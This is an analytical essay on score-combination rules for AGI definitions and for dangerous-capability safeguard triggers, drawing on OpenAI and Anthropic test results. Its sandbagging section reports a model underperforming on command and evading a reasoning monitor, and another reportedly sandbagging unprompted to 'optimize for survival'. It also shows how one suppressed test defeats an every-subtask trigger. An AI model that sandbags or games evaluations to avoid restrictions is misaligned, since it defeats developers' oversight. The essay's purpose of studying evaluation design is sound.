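| Each job needs all three, with retries until each part succeeds | Expected number of attempts | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Every job is in the system's weakest subject | Lowest score | 74% | 80% |

The product is the geometric mean raised to the power k, and the expected number of attempts is k divided by the harmonic mean, so both means have a natural use. But System A is better in the first three cases, including the two where the job needs every subject. Even when a job needs every subtask, the minimum is the right measure of how good a system is only if extra strength elsewhere is useless. On a factory line, for example, a fast packing machine can't make up for a slow bottling machine. Extra strength is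 also useless against an opponent who searches for a system's weakest point and attacks only there.

A minimum makes more sense as a pass mark. If a pharmacist's assistant must read prescriptions, calculate doses and check for interactions, an employer can set a standard for each task below which the assistant is unsafe, and no skill at dosage makes up for misreading the label. An every-subtask rule is right for such a job under three conditions:

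- The end result needs every subtask.
- Neither the system nor the people around it can work around a failure.
- Each test validly measures the ability the job needs.

The same logic can apply to dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, treats three cyber skills as jointly required for a serious threat.

Fourati's principle of "coherent sufficiency" requires that no essential ability be so weak that it rules out generality. This is closer to a pass mark than to a power mean, which sets no minimum for each ability. A power mean penalises a system for scoring 70% in one ability and 100% in another even if 70% is plenty, and it can give a passing total to a system with one ability below any sensible minimum. The old Metaculus criterion expressed sufficiency more directly by requiring at least 75% in every subject.

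### Does GPT-5's memory meet the conditions?

Some of the people who proposed the average agree that long-term memory is a bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a form of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% in total but had no memory storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, accepts in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link".

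Whether a job needs long-term memory depends on how long the job lasts. A model that answers a legal question in one session can forget it afterwards, but an assistant that works with the same client for a year has to remember what the client said months earlier.

The disagreement about workarounds is harder to settle. A model with a large context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) can reread its earlier notes, which looks a lot like remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues call both this and using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall "capability contortions", which they think give a false impression of general ability. Khoja and Hiscott add that long contexts are impractical over weeks or months.

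That objection is good if the workaround fails, but not if it merely differs from what people do. A person who keeps a diary because of a poor memory may still do the job well. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They also recognise that this has a drawback, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

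Someone studying artificial minds wants to know which abilities the model has on its own, so they should score its memory without the notes. Someone deciding whether to give the model a job should include them. If the notes raised GPT-5's memory storage score to 30%, its combined score would rise from 24% to 55%, so deciding whether the notes count as cheating affects the combined score more than any measured ability does.

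The third condition, a valid test, is also uncertain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that tests validated on people may not measure the same thing in machines, and that differences in memory, tools and prompts may make scores hard to compare. A low score is especially likely to have a cause other than lack of ability. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 35% and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24%, but DeepSeek-R1 had the lower harmonic mean (6.8% against 9.8%) because of a few very low scores, some of them worse than guessing. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below guessing mostly came from models that reached their output limit before giving a final answer. Such a score on a geometric shapes task, for example, is weak evidence that the model can't recognise shapes.

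### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

An average is the better measure when the subtasks are samples of one broad ability. A vocabulary test might use 50 words to estimate how many others a person knows, and nobody should fail it for missing one rare word. The lowest-scoring part of such a test mainly shows which part was hardest.

Benchmarks without a common human standard shouldn't share a common minimum. Fourati's second dataset covers 17 benchmarks, including two mathematics contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on AIME 2025 and 0.5% on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder problems. Judged by its lowest score, the model would seem almost incapable, although few people could do well on AIME.

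An average also makes sense when tools or people can handle the subtasks a system does badly. A law firm can send its chemistry questions to a chemist or to another model. The weakness then costs the firm roughly what the extra help costs, which depends on how often the work requires it. The average should therefore weight each subtask by its share of the actual work, and a system that can't do a rare subtask at all may be only slightly less useful than one that can.

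Fourati replies that mental abilities aren't so separable, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage. This is the best argument for a stricter measure, but much of the evidence Fourati gives for it concerns people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but that doesn't show that each ability is necessary for the rest. It could support an average, since subtasks whose scores rise and fall together look like samples of one broad ability. Evidence from AI systems would have to show that a weakness in one ability causes failures in real work that seems to depend on others. Burnell and colleagues say that research still has to establish how their ten abilities relate to practical performance.

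People's abilities are uneven too. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults in each of the ten abilities, and they treat scoring above the median in all ten as an important pattern. Few people would meet that standard. About one in a thousand would if the abilities were independent, and about one in 11 would if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. A system that just passes therefore has more even abilities than most people, and failing doesn't show that a system is less capable than a typical person.

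Fourati has a fair answer, which is that GPT-5's memory is missing, rather than slightly below the human median. Nearly everyone would pass a much lower minimum, but GPT-5 would still fail it.

### Who divides up the subtasks?

Every rule depends on the list of subtasks, but the strict ones depend on it far more. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, while Burnell and colleagues put both under memory. If we average GPT-5's two memory scores into one and change nothing else, the results change as follows.

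| Measure for GPT-5 | Ten abilities | Nine, with one for long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 47% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 20% |

Dividing abilities more finely can lower a model's geometric mean even though the model hasn't changed. The ten abilities consist of 47 narrower ones, and GPT-5 scored zero in many of them. Its 60% in auditory processing came from transcribing speech perfectly and having a fairly good voice, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. Fourati uses such cases to argue that even 24% is too generous. With the original weights and Fourati's constant, the geometric mean of all 47 scores is about 1%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 57%.

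The same thing happens with the 17 benchmarks. Averaging Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the two mathematics contests into one subtask would raise its harmonic mean from 7% to 29%, but its arithmetic mean only from 55% to 56%.

The result also depends on which abilities are left out. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills. Including them could give a text-based model another zero, which would lower an average by a few points but remove nearly all of a score based on the minimum. The 17 benchmarks include no test of long-term memory storage. GPT-5.1 averages 58% on them, the same as GPT-5 on the ten abilities, but its combined score is about 37%, compared with 24% for GPT-5. Fourati acknowledges that a total means little if the list omits essential abilities.

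Critics and developers can both manipulate a minimum score through the choice of subtasks. A critic can nearly always find some narrow skill in which a system scores zero, and a developer can merge that skill with a stronger one. A developer can also raise an average by adding subtasks the model is good at, but any one addition to a long list has a small effect. An evaluator who wants to use a minimum should therefore justify each subtask separately, before seeing the scores, by naming the work that would fail without that skill. It isn't enough that psychologists list the skill as a separate ability.

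Defenders of the average can also reply that their definition requires 100% for AGI. At 100%, the average and worst-subtask rules are identical, because no ability can score above 100% to offset a weaker one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition this way, as requiring parity with people in every ability. On this view, the average only measures progress towards a goal that requires every subtask to pass.

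Khoja and Hiscott use a lower threshold of 95% when they forecast the arrival of AGI, but with only ten abilities this still limits how much one can offset another. Even if nine abilities are perfect, the tenth has to exceed 50% for the average to exceed 95%. In general, an average of a over k subtasks guarantees a lowest score of at least

100 − k(100 − a).

The minimum score that an average guarantees on every subtask falls quickly as the number of subtasks grows. With MMLU's 57 subjects, a model could average 90% and still score zero on one of them. The average would have to reach about 99.6% to guarantee at least 75% in every subject.

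## How do these rules behave as triggers for AI safeguards?

A rule that sets a minimum for every subtask produces few false passes and many false fails. This makes it a cautious way to certify competence, where a false pass is the worse mistake because people will rely on a system that isn't good enough. When passing instead makes a developer add safeguards, a false fail is worse because a dangerous model then reaches the public without them. The rule is therefore a risky trigger unless each minimum is low enough for a dangerous model to reach it almost every time.

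Suppose a developer has several tests for the same dangerous capability. A model with the capability passes each test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes each one 5% of the time by luck. The table shows how often a trigger fires if the results are independent.

| Number of tests | Every-subtask rule, dangerous model | Every-subtask rule, harmless model | Any-subtask rule, dangerous model | Any-subtask rule, harmless model |
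|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 35% | practically zero | practically 100% | 40% |

A trigger that requires a pass on all three tests misses more than a quarter of dangerous models. A trigger that requires a pass on at least one of ten tests raises a false alarm for two in five harmless models. Positive correlation between the results would lower both error rates.

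The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. With three tests, changing from the every-subtask rule to the any-subtask rule detects 27 percentage points more of the dangerous models and raises false alarms by about 14 points. If a share q of models is dangerous, the change is worthwhile when a missed detection costs more than about

0.53 × (1 − q)/q

times as much as a false alarm. That is about five times if one model in ten is dangerous, and about 52 times if one in a hundred is. A false alarm delays a release and obstructs some legitimate users, while a missed detection could contribute to a severe attack, so even the higher ratio is plausible for the worst capabilities.

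### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, divides tests for dangerous capabilities into two kinds. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so failing it is evidence that the model is safe. Rule-in tests are ones that only a dangerous model should pass. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests need a higher bar and usually involve trials with human participants.

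If several rule-out tests each measure something the capability requires, failing any one rules the capability out, so a trigger should fire only when the model passes them all. If several rule-in tests are each conclusive, the trigger should fire when the model passes any one of them.

This logic is exact for true scores but less reliable for observed scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and takes three independent rule-out tests. A dangerous model passes each test 90% of the time, and a harmless model passes each 50% of the time. If the model fails at least one test, it still has a 24% chance of being dangerous. That chance would fall to 3% if a dangerous model passed each test 99% of the time. Passing all three tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because one in eight harmless models would also pass all three.

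### OpenAI's three cyber tests

OpenAI used an every-subtask rule of this kind for hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for models at the "High" level. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

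OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, explains how the company tested for this level. OpenAI examined past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either route and found that every one had required three skills. It then chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag problems, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer | At least one success in 12 attempts |
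| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities in web applications | Average success over three attempts at each of 34 challenges |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | At least one success in 16 trials of each scenario |

OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The tests are easier than real attacks, so doing well on them isn't enough. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders and fewer distractions than real ones.

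The case for "necessary" is weaker and rests on the past incidents. The attackers needed all three skills, but a model doesn't have to supply every skill its user needs. A criminal group with experienced operators may lack only the exploits, and a model that provided them would remove that bottleneck even if it failed the consistency test. A model could also have a necessary skill and still fail the test for it. For example, it could be inconsistent at attacking web applications but consistent at attacking operating systems, which CVE-Bench doesn't measure.

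The addendum's text gives no numerical cut-offs for the three tests, so outsiders can't check the result or calculate the rule's error rates. OpenAI's leadership and an internal safety group reviewed the scores alongside other evidence and decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for High.

### One success in 16 trials

The Cyber Range results came from 11 scenarios. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials, and its overall score was the percentage of scenarios it passed. OpenAI reported scores of 81.8% (nine scenarios) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 63.6% (seven) for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 72.7% (eight) for GPT-5.2-Codex. The test applies an any-subtask rule to the trials and an average rule to the scenarios, and it is one part of an every-subtask rule.

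If a model succeeds in each trial with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a scenario with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per trial | Chance of passing a scenario | Expected passes out of 11 | Chance of passing all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1.6 | practically zero |
| 5% | 56% | 6.2 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 81% | 9.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 97% | 10.7 | 73% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 11.0 | practically 100% |

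A model that succeeded in one trial out of ten in every scenario would be expected to pass nine of the 11, the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model that always succeeded in nine scenarios and never in the other two would get the same score. Readers can't tell these two models apart from the published percentages, although consistency is one of the three skills OpenAI considers essential.

A lenient rule for trials is still sensible for a trigger if attempts are cheap and an attacker can tell when one has worked. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.2-Codex for OpenAI, put the average cost of a success at $5.90 to $32.80, depending on the type of challenge. At those prices an attacker could easily afford 16 attempts. A low success rate protects a target mainly when failed attempts alert its defenders, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

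Failing a scenario is weak evidence that a model can't complete it. A model with a 10% success rate per trial fails all 16 trials about 19% of the time, and one with a 5% rate does so 44% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, which might reflect a real loss of ability or bad luck. If all three models had a 10% success rate per trial in every scenario, the standard deviation of their scores would be 1.3 scenarios, so chance alone could easily produce scores of seven, eight and nine passes.

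### From a failed test to "cannot rule out"

Two months later, OpenAI gave its next coding model the safeguards for High cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first to reach the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level, but could no longer rule it out.

This made passing all three tests sufficient grounds for action, though not proof of danger. OpenAI calls the cut-offs "canary thresholds" because passing them all is a warning that a model might be dangerous. An every-subtask rule is much better used as a warning like this than as a demand for proof of danger on every test, but it works only if the thresholds are low. Three independent tests have a 95% chance of all detecting a dangerous model if each detects it 98.3% of the time. With ten tests, each would need to detect it 99.5% of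 the time.

The published scores suggest that at least one threshold was quite high. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and didn't meet the consistency requirement, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and did. If OpenAI used the same threshold both times and judged consistency by this score alone, the threshold was between 87% and 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the scores correspond to 89 and 92 successes out of 102.

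A difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. If GPT-5.2-Codex had an 87% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed at least 92 times in about 23% of runs of the evaluation. The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to solve a given challenge either nearly always or hardly ever. Even so, a difference this small is a poor basis for deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards.

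The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag problems, so the clearest change was on Cyber Range. By then OpenAI had added four scenarios, for a total of 15.

| Model | Score on 11 scenarios | Score on 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 63.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 80% |

GPT-5.2-Codex's score fell 19 points, although the model hadn't changed, because it failed all four new scenarios. The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is seven passes out of 15, although OpenAI lists no results for that model on the new scenarios. Adding hard scenarios is a reasonable way to keep a test useful as models improve, but if the required percentage stays the same, each one added makes the trigger less likely to fire.

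Shortcuts in the test environment also affected the count. GPT-5.2-Codex had passed one scenario by a route the designers hadn't intended. OpenAI closed the route, and GPT-5.3-Codex then failed that scenario. (OpenAI attributes the earlier pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its commentary, but both published tables list it under GPT-5.2-Codex.) GPT-5.3-Codex found unintended routes in two other scenarios. After OpenAI closed them, it solved one scenario properly and failed the other. Successes by unintended routes shouldn't count toward a certificate, because they don't show the intended skill, but they arguably should count toward a trigger, since real attackers also find overlooked weaknesses.

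The decision also depended on which tests OpenAI treated as necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had required this as a fourth test, the model would not have received High safeguards. On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, though Irregular ran the two models with different software.

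### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

The definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High, contains an any-subtask rule. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that preliminary test results for an unreleased model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule out this level. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all agentic use of the model, and expanded tests of its safeguards.

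By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had stated that the model met the Critical threshold, so "cannot rule out" was a first stage that lasted 25 days. A two-stage trigger can tolerate more false alarms, because the developer can lift the temporary restrictions if later tests are reassuring.

Strong evidence supported the final decision, but not all of the evidence did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both, with experts supervising but not guiding it. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of developing attacks from known flaws, though OpenAI thinks prior exposure to those flaws may have inflated the score.

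Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges, but it solved 86 of another set of 226, none of them in the hardest group of seven, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If Critical had required success on every external test, Astra would not have met the threshold. OpenAI instead gave most weight to what the model had shown it could do, which is the right approach when a definition requires only one of two conditions to be met.

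By then OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests because newer models scored too close to the maximum. A fixed rule based on the three tests would have lasted less than a year.

### A different rule for biology

OpenAI doesn't apply the every-subtask rule to biological risks. It uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. Astra had these results:

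| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, learned mainly through practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two thresholds on its ordinary scores and three after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High on that basis. Neither set of scores would have triggered an every-subtask rule, because Astra was below the threshold on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology, although that model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

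No analysis of past incidents suggests that someone must pass all four tests to be dangerous, and the tests overlap, so three passes are reasonable grounds for caution. OpenAI doesn't say whether two would have been enough, which matters because the tacit knowledge result depends entirely on the adjustment for refusals. The test has only 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra refused 16 of them. Counting all 16 as correct gives an upper limit on what the model knows. That suits a trigger, but someone certifying the model's knowledge of biology would want a lower limit.

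OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology. Astra fell short on all of them, so every rule gives the same result.

### How Anthropic combined its tests

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, included a count rule for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. The threshold was passing half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant completing it in at least 10% of attempts. The policy was unclear about whether crossing this threshold required stronger safeguards or was only an early warning.

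Such a rule is much more sensitive than one that requires success on every task. Suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model's true success rate is exactly 10% on all of them. The model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once on a given task, which is enough to reach the threshold for that task. It therefore has about a 91% chance of reaching the threshold on at least five tasks, but only a 1% chance of reaching it on all ten.

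By May 2025, Anthropic was using a different rule for almost every test. The table shows Claude Opus 4's results on several tests relevant to ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards the company then applied to its models.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, four subtests of biology research skills | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 | 17 |
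| Designs for ten pathogens | Complete success on at least one | None |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.5 times |

The LAB-Bench threshold had to be met on every subtask, and Claude Opus 4 missed it because it was well below human level at interpreting figures. Someone using the model to plan an experiment could probably read the figures without help, so missing the threshold is weak evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic also ran the test without giving the model search or bioinformatics tools.

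Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level, even though it hadn't established that it had. In the planning trial, people using the model scored 63%, compared with 25% for those without it. This result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to be reassuring, and each group had only eight to ten people.

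Neither simple rule matches Anthropic's decisions. If a model had to cross every threshold to trigger the extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4 would not have received them. If crossing any one threshold were enough, Claude Sonnet 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have received them too, because both exceeded the experts' average on the virology questions. Anthropic considered that test too easy to be informative and kept both models at the lower level.

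Anthropic also weighed the results together when it tested whether models could automate AI research. In one suite of machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4 exceeded the threshold for training a simulated four-legged robot in its best run. It also passed some versions of a task on speeding up code, but not the hardest. These results would have triggered an any-subtask rule. Anthropic ruled out the next level because the model was well below the thresholds on most tests and every researcher it surveyed agreed that the model couldn't do the work of an entry-level colleague.

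Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, and its final capability report included the best score that any version achieved on each test. This made all its triggers more sensitive. If five equally capable versions take a test with a standard error of 4 points, the best score will be 4.7 points above the true score on average. For a trigger, this upward bias is safer than the downward bias introduced by choosing the minimum.

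### What replaced the fixed thresholds

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability. It also turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that triggered more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It explains that the company can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning about the risks.

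The policy still combines conditions in its definitions. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if either of two things happens:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress is, or is expected to be, at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, and automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.

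Progress at a steady rate doesn't meet the second condition, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. But the link to automation only has to be plausible, so the trigger is more likely to fire than if Anthropic had to prove what caused the faster progress.

Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks, or may trigger safeguards well before a model is dangerous. Several of the two companies' tests became useless within a year or two, which supports this argument. But outsiders can calculate how often a fixed rule will make each kind of mistake, and they can see when a developer departs from it. They can do neither with a "cannot rule out" standard unless the developer states how much doubt is enough. A developer could keep some of the advantages of both approaches by setting fixed, low thresholds for temporary safeguards, then using judgement to decide whether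 to keep the safeguards.

### Underperformance on a single subtask

When a high score leads to restrictions rather than a certificate, a model may have less reason to do its best, and its developer may have little reason to make it try harder. An every-subtask trigger is especially vulnerable to this because one low score is enough to keep it from firing.

Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Suppose a model has a true score of 84.8% on three such tests, the threshold is 75%, and it sandbags by the same amount on one of them. Ignoring chance error, the three rules give these results:

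| Rule | Relevant score without sandbagging | Relevant score with one test suppressed | Does the trigger still fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-subtask | 84.8% | 68.9% | No |
| Average | 84.8% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Any-subtask | 84.8% | 84.8% | Yes |

A count rule is also fairly robust to deliberate failure. In the earlier example with ten replication tasks, a model that deliberately failed one task would still trigger the rule 83% of the time, down from 91%.

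Monitoring may not reveal that a model has deliberately underperformed on a test. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the WMDP questions on which it had sandbagged. The same monitor flagged nearly all such questions for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

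These experiments show only what Astra can do when instructed. There is less evidence that models sandbag unprompted, but some comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. According to OpenAI's summary, the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

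Weak elicitation, the failure to get a model's best performance, can lower a score even without deliberate underperformance. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or only partly answered 30% of the tacit knowledge questions, which made it look less capable than similar models. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up or asked for hints during Irregular's tests, the testers had to restart it. Astra scored 0% on a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, although guessing among the five candidates would presumably have scored about 20%. This score probably reflects how the model answered as well as what it knew, but it would have kept an every-subtask rule from triggering safeguards.

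Developers can correct for refusals by counting them as successes, or by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Giving the model more attempts also helps, but only when an attacker could recognise the right answer. On a set of creative biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on single attempts and 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30. Anthropic relied on the single-attempt average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct.

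None of these corrections deals with a model that deliberately gives a plausible wrong answer. An any-subtask trigger can at least make this harder, because the model has to deliberately fail every test it could pass. If evaluators have a 10% chance of noticing each deliberate failure, independently of the others, they will notice at least one of three 27% of the time and at least one of ten 65% of the time. Under an every-subtask rule, the model needs to fail only one test, so the chance of noticing stays at 10% however many tests the developer adds.

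## Which rules lie between the minimum and the average, and how do they compare?

An evaluator may find the every-subtask rule too dependent on luck and the average rule too lenient. One compromise is to relax the every-subtask rule by lowering the minimum or allowing a few failures. The other is to keep the minimum but make the scores less noisy, by merging subtasks or combining each score with information from the rest of the test. Several of these compromises pass good systems far more often, but only because they no longer detect a single severe weakness.

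### An average with a floor

The simplest compromise requires a good average and sets a lower minimum, or floor, for each subtask:

(s₁ + … + sₖ)/k ≥ a and min(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ f, with f below a.

The old Metaculus criterion combined both kinds of threshold, requiring an average of at least 90% and a score of at least 75% on every subtask. Erasmus University Rotterdam introduced the same kind of rule for first-year psychology students in 2011. Most Dutch universities require a pass in every course, but Rotterdam required an average of 6.0 out of 10 with no grade below 4.0. Critics complained that students would carry gaps in their knowledge into the second year.

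Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, simulated such rules for students taking 8 or 12 tests, varying the tests' reliability, the correlation between them and the number of retakes. The table shows the results for a required average of 5.5, averaged over all these conditions. It gives false fails as a percentage of the students whose true scores met the rule, and false passes as a percentage of those whose true scores didn't.

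| Floor on each test | False fails | False passes | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 3.0 | 7% | 49% | 10% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| 5.0 | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| 5.5 (every test must be passed) | 31% | 21% | 24% |

Raising the floor reduces false passes but increases false fails. The 62% applies to very few students, so it is less alarming than it looks. The three error rates together imply that about 93% of the simulated students truly met the pure average rule and about 30% truly met the every-test rule. Each row therefore measures errors against a different standard, so the last column doesn't show which rule a university should prefer.

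*Een vergelijking van compensatoir en conjunctief toetsen in het hoger onderwijs*, a Dutch comparison of the average and every-test rules, recommends treating the nature of a rule and its precision as separate questions. It also warns that averaging may prevent false fails but allow more false passes. An evaluator should first decide which true scores deserve to pass, then find the rule on observed scores that produces the fewest errors.

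### Counts, percentiles and the worst tenth

A count rule lets a good system pass even if it fails a few subjects by bad luck. The earlier system has a true score of 80% in all 57 subjects, and each subject has 100 questions and a 75% minimum. Allowing three failures raises its pass rate from 0.5% to 25%, and allowing five raises it to 62%. An evaluator who wanted the system to pass 95% of the time would have to allow nine.

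The minimum and the permitted number of failures affect each other, so choosing them separately makes little sense. *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests in personnel*, a study of hiring decisions, presents a model that optimises both together. Its example is a rule that applicants must pass a majority of the tests.

A count rule ignores how badly a system fails. If the rule allows three failures, a system can score zero in three subjects and still pass. Doctors could likewise pass the PLAB2 exam while failing up to seven stations. Adding a minimum score for each subject, set below the pass mark, would limit how badly a system could do in any subject and still pass.

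Requiring a low percentile of the subject scores to reach the minimum sounds like a different idea, but it's a count rule under another name. By the usual definition, the tenth percentile of 57 scores is the sixth lowest, which reaches 75% exactly when no more than five scores are below 75%. (Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores, which changes the result slightly.)

The mean of the worst tenth does take the size of each failure into account. With 57 subjects, the evaluator averages the six lowest scores:

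(s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍₆₎)/6 ≥ c,

where s₍₁₎ is the lowest score, s₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. This average varies less than the single lowest score, but choosing the lowest scores still biases it downwards. For the system at 80% everywhere, it averages about 73%.

The mean of the worst tenth is also bad at detecting one weak subject. Suppose a system has a true score of 90% in 56 subjects and 60% in the remaining one. Its six lowest scores will typically be 60% and five scores averaging about 84%, so their mean is about 80%. The weak subject would have to score below about 28% to bring the mean under 75%. The system with the 60% subject scores higher on this measure than the uniform 80% system, so no threshold could reliably fail the first and pass the second.

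### Merging subtasks

An evaluator can also combine related subjects into groups and apply the minimum rule to the group scores. Merging 57 subjects into 19 groups of three gives each group 300 questions. The standard error of a group score is smaller than that of a subject score by a factor of √3, and fewer scores can fall below the threshold. The system with 80% accuracy in every subject passes all 19 groups 76% of the time.

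A group score is itself an average, so it can hide a weak subject. If the subject at 60% shares a group with two at 90%, the group's true score is 80%, and the group nearly always passes.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011), a guide to reporting scores on parts of a test, gives the example of merging "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one physics score. This is reasonable if nobody needs to know whether the two scores differ. Merging virology with sociology just to get a larger subtask would defeat the purpose of the minimum.

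### Pulling noisy scores towards the mean

A more refined method keeps every subtask but estimates its true score from all the results. The oldest version is Kelley's formula, named after the statistician Truman Kelley:

estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × mean score.

Here r is the reliability. For one AI system tested on many subjects, it is the share of the variance between the system's subject scores that isn't due to chance. If r = 1, each estimate equals the observed score, and if r = 0, every estimate equals the mean.

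Gemma 27B's scores on 20 MMLU subjects had a mean of 78.5% and a reliability of about 0.90. Its 48% in Global Facts therefore becomes

0.90 × 48 + 0.10 × 78.5 = 51%.

The correction is small because most of the differences were real. For a system whose true score is 80% in every subject, the reliability is zero, and the correction raises an observed 71% in its worst subject to 80%.

These estimates also predict the result of a retest. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2006) describes a method for estimating how consistently a test passes the same people, which can start from either the observed score or Kelley's estimate. The choice makes a large difference in this example. The system would reach 75% on a retest about 22% of the time if its true score were 71%, and 91% of the time if it were 80%.

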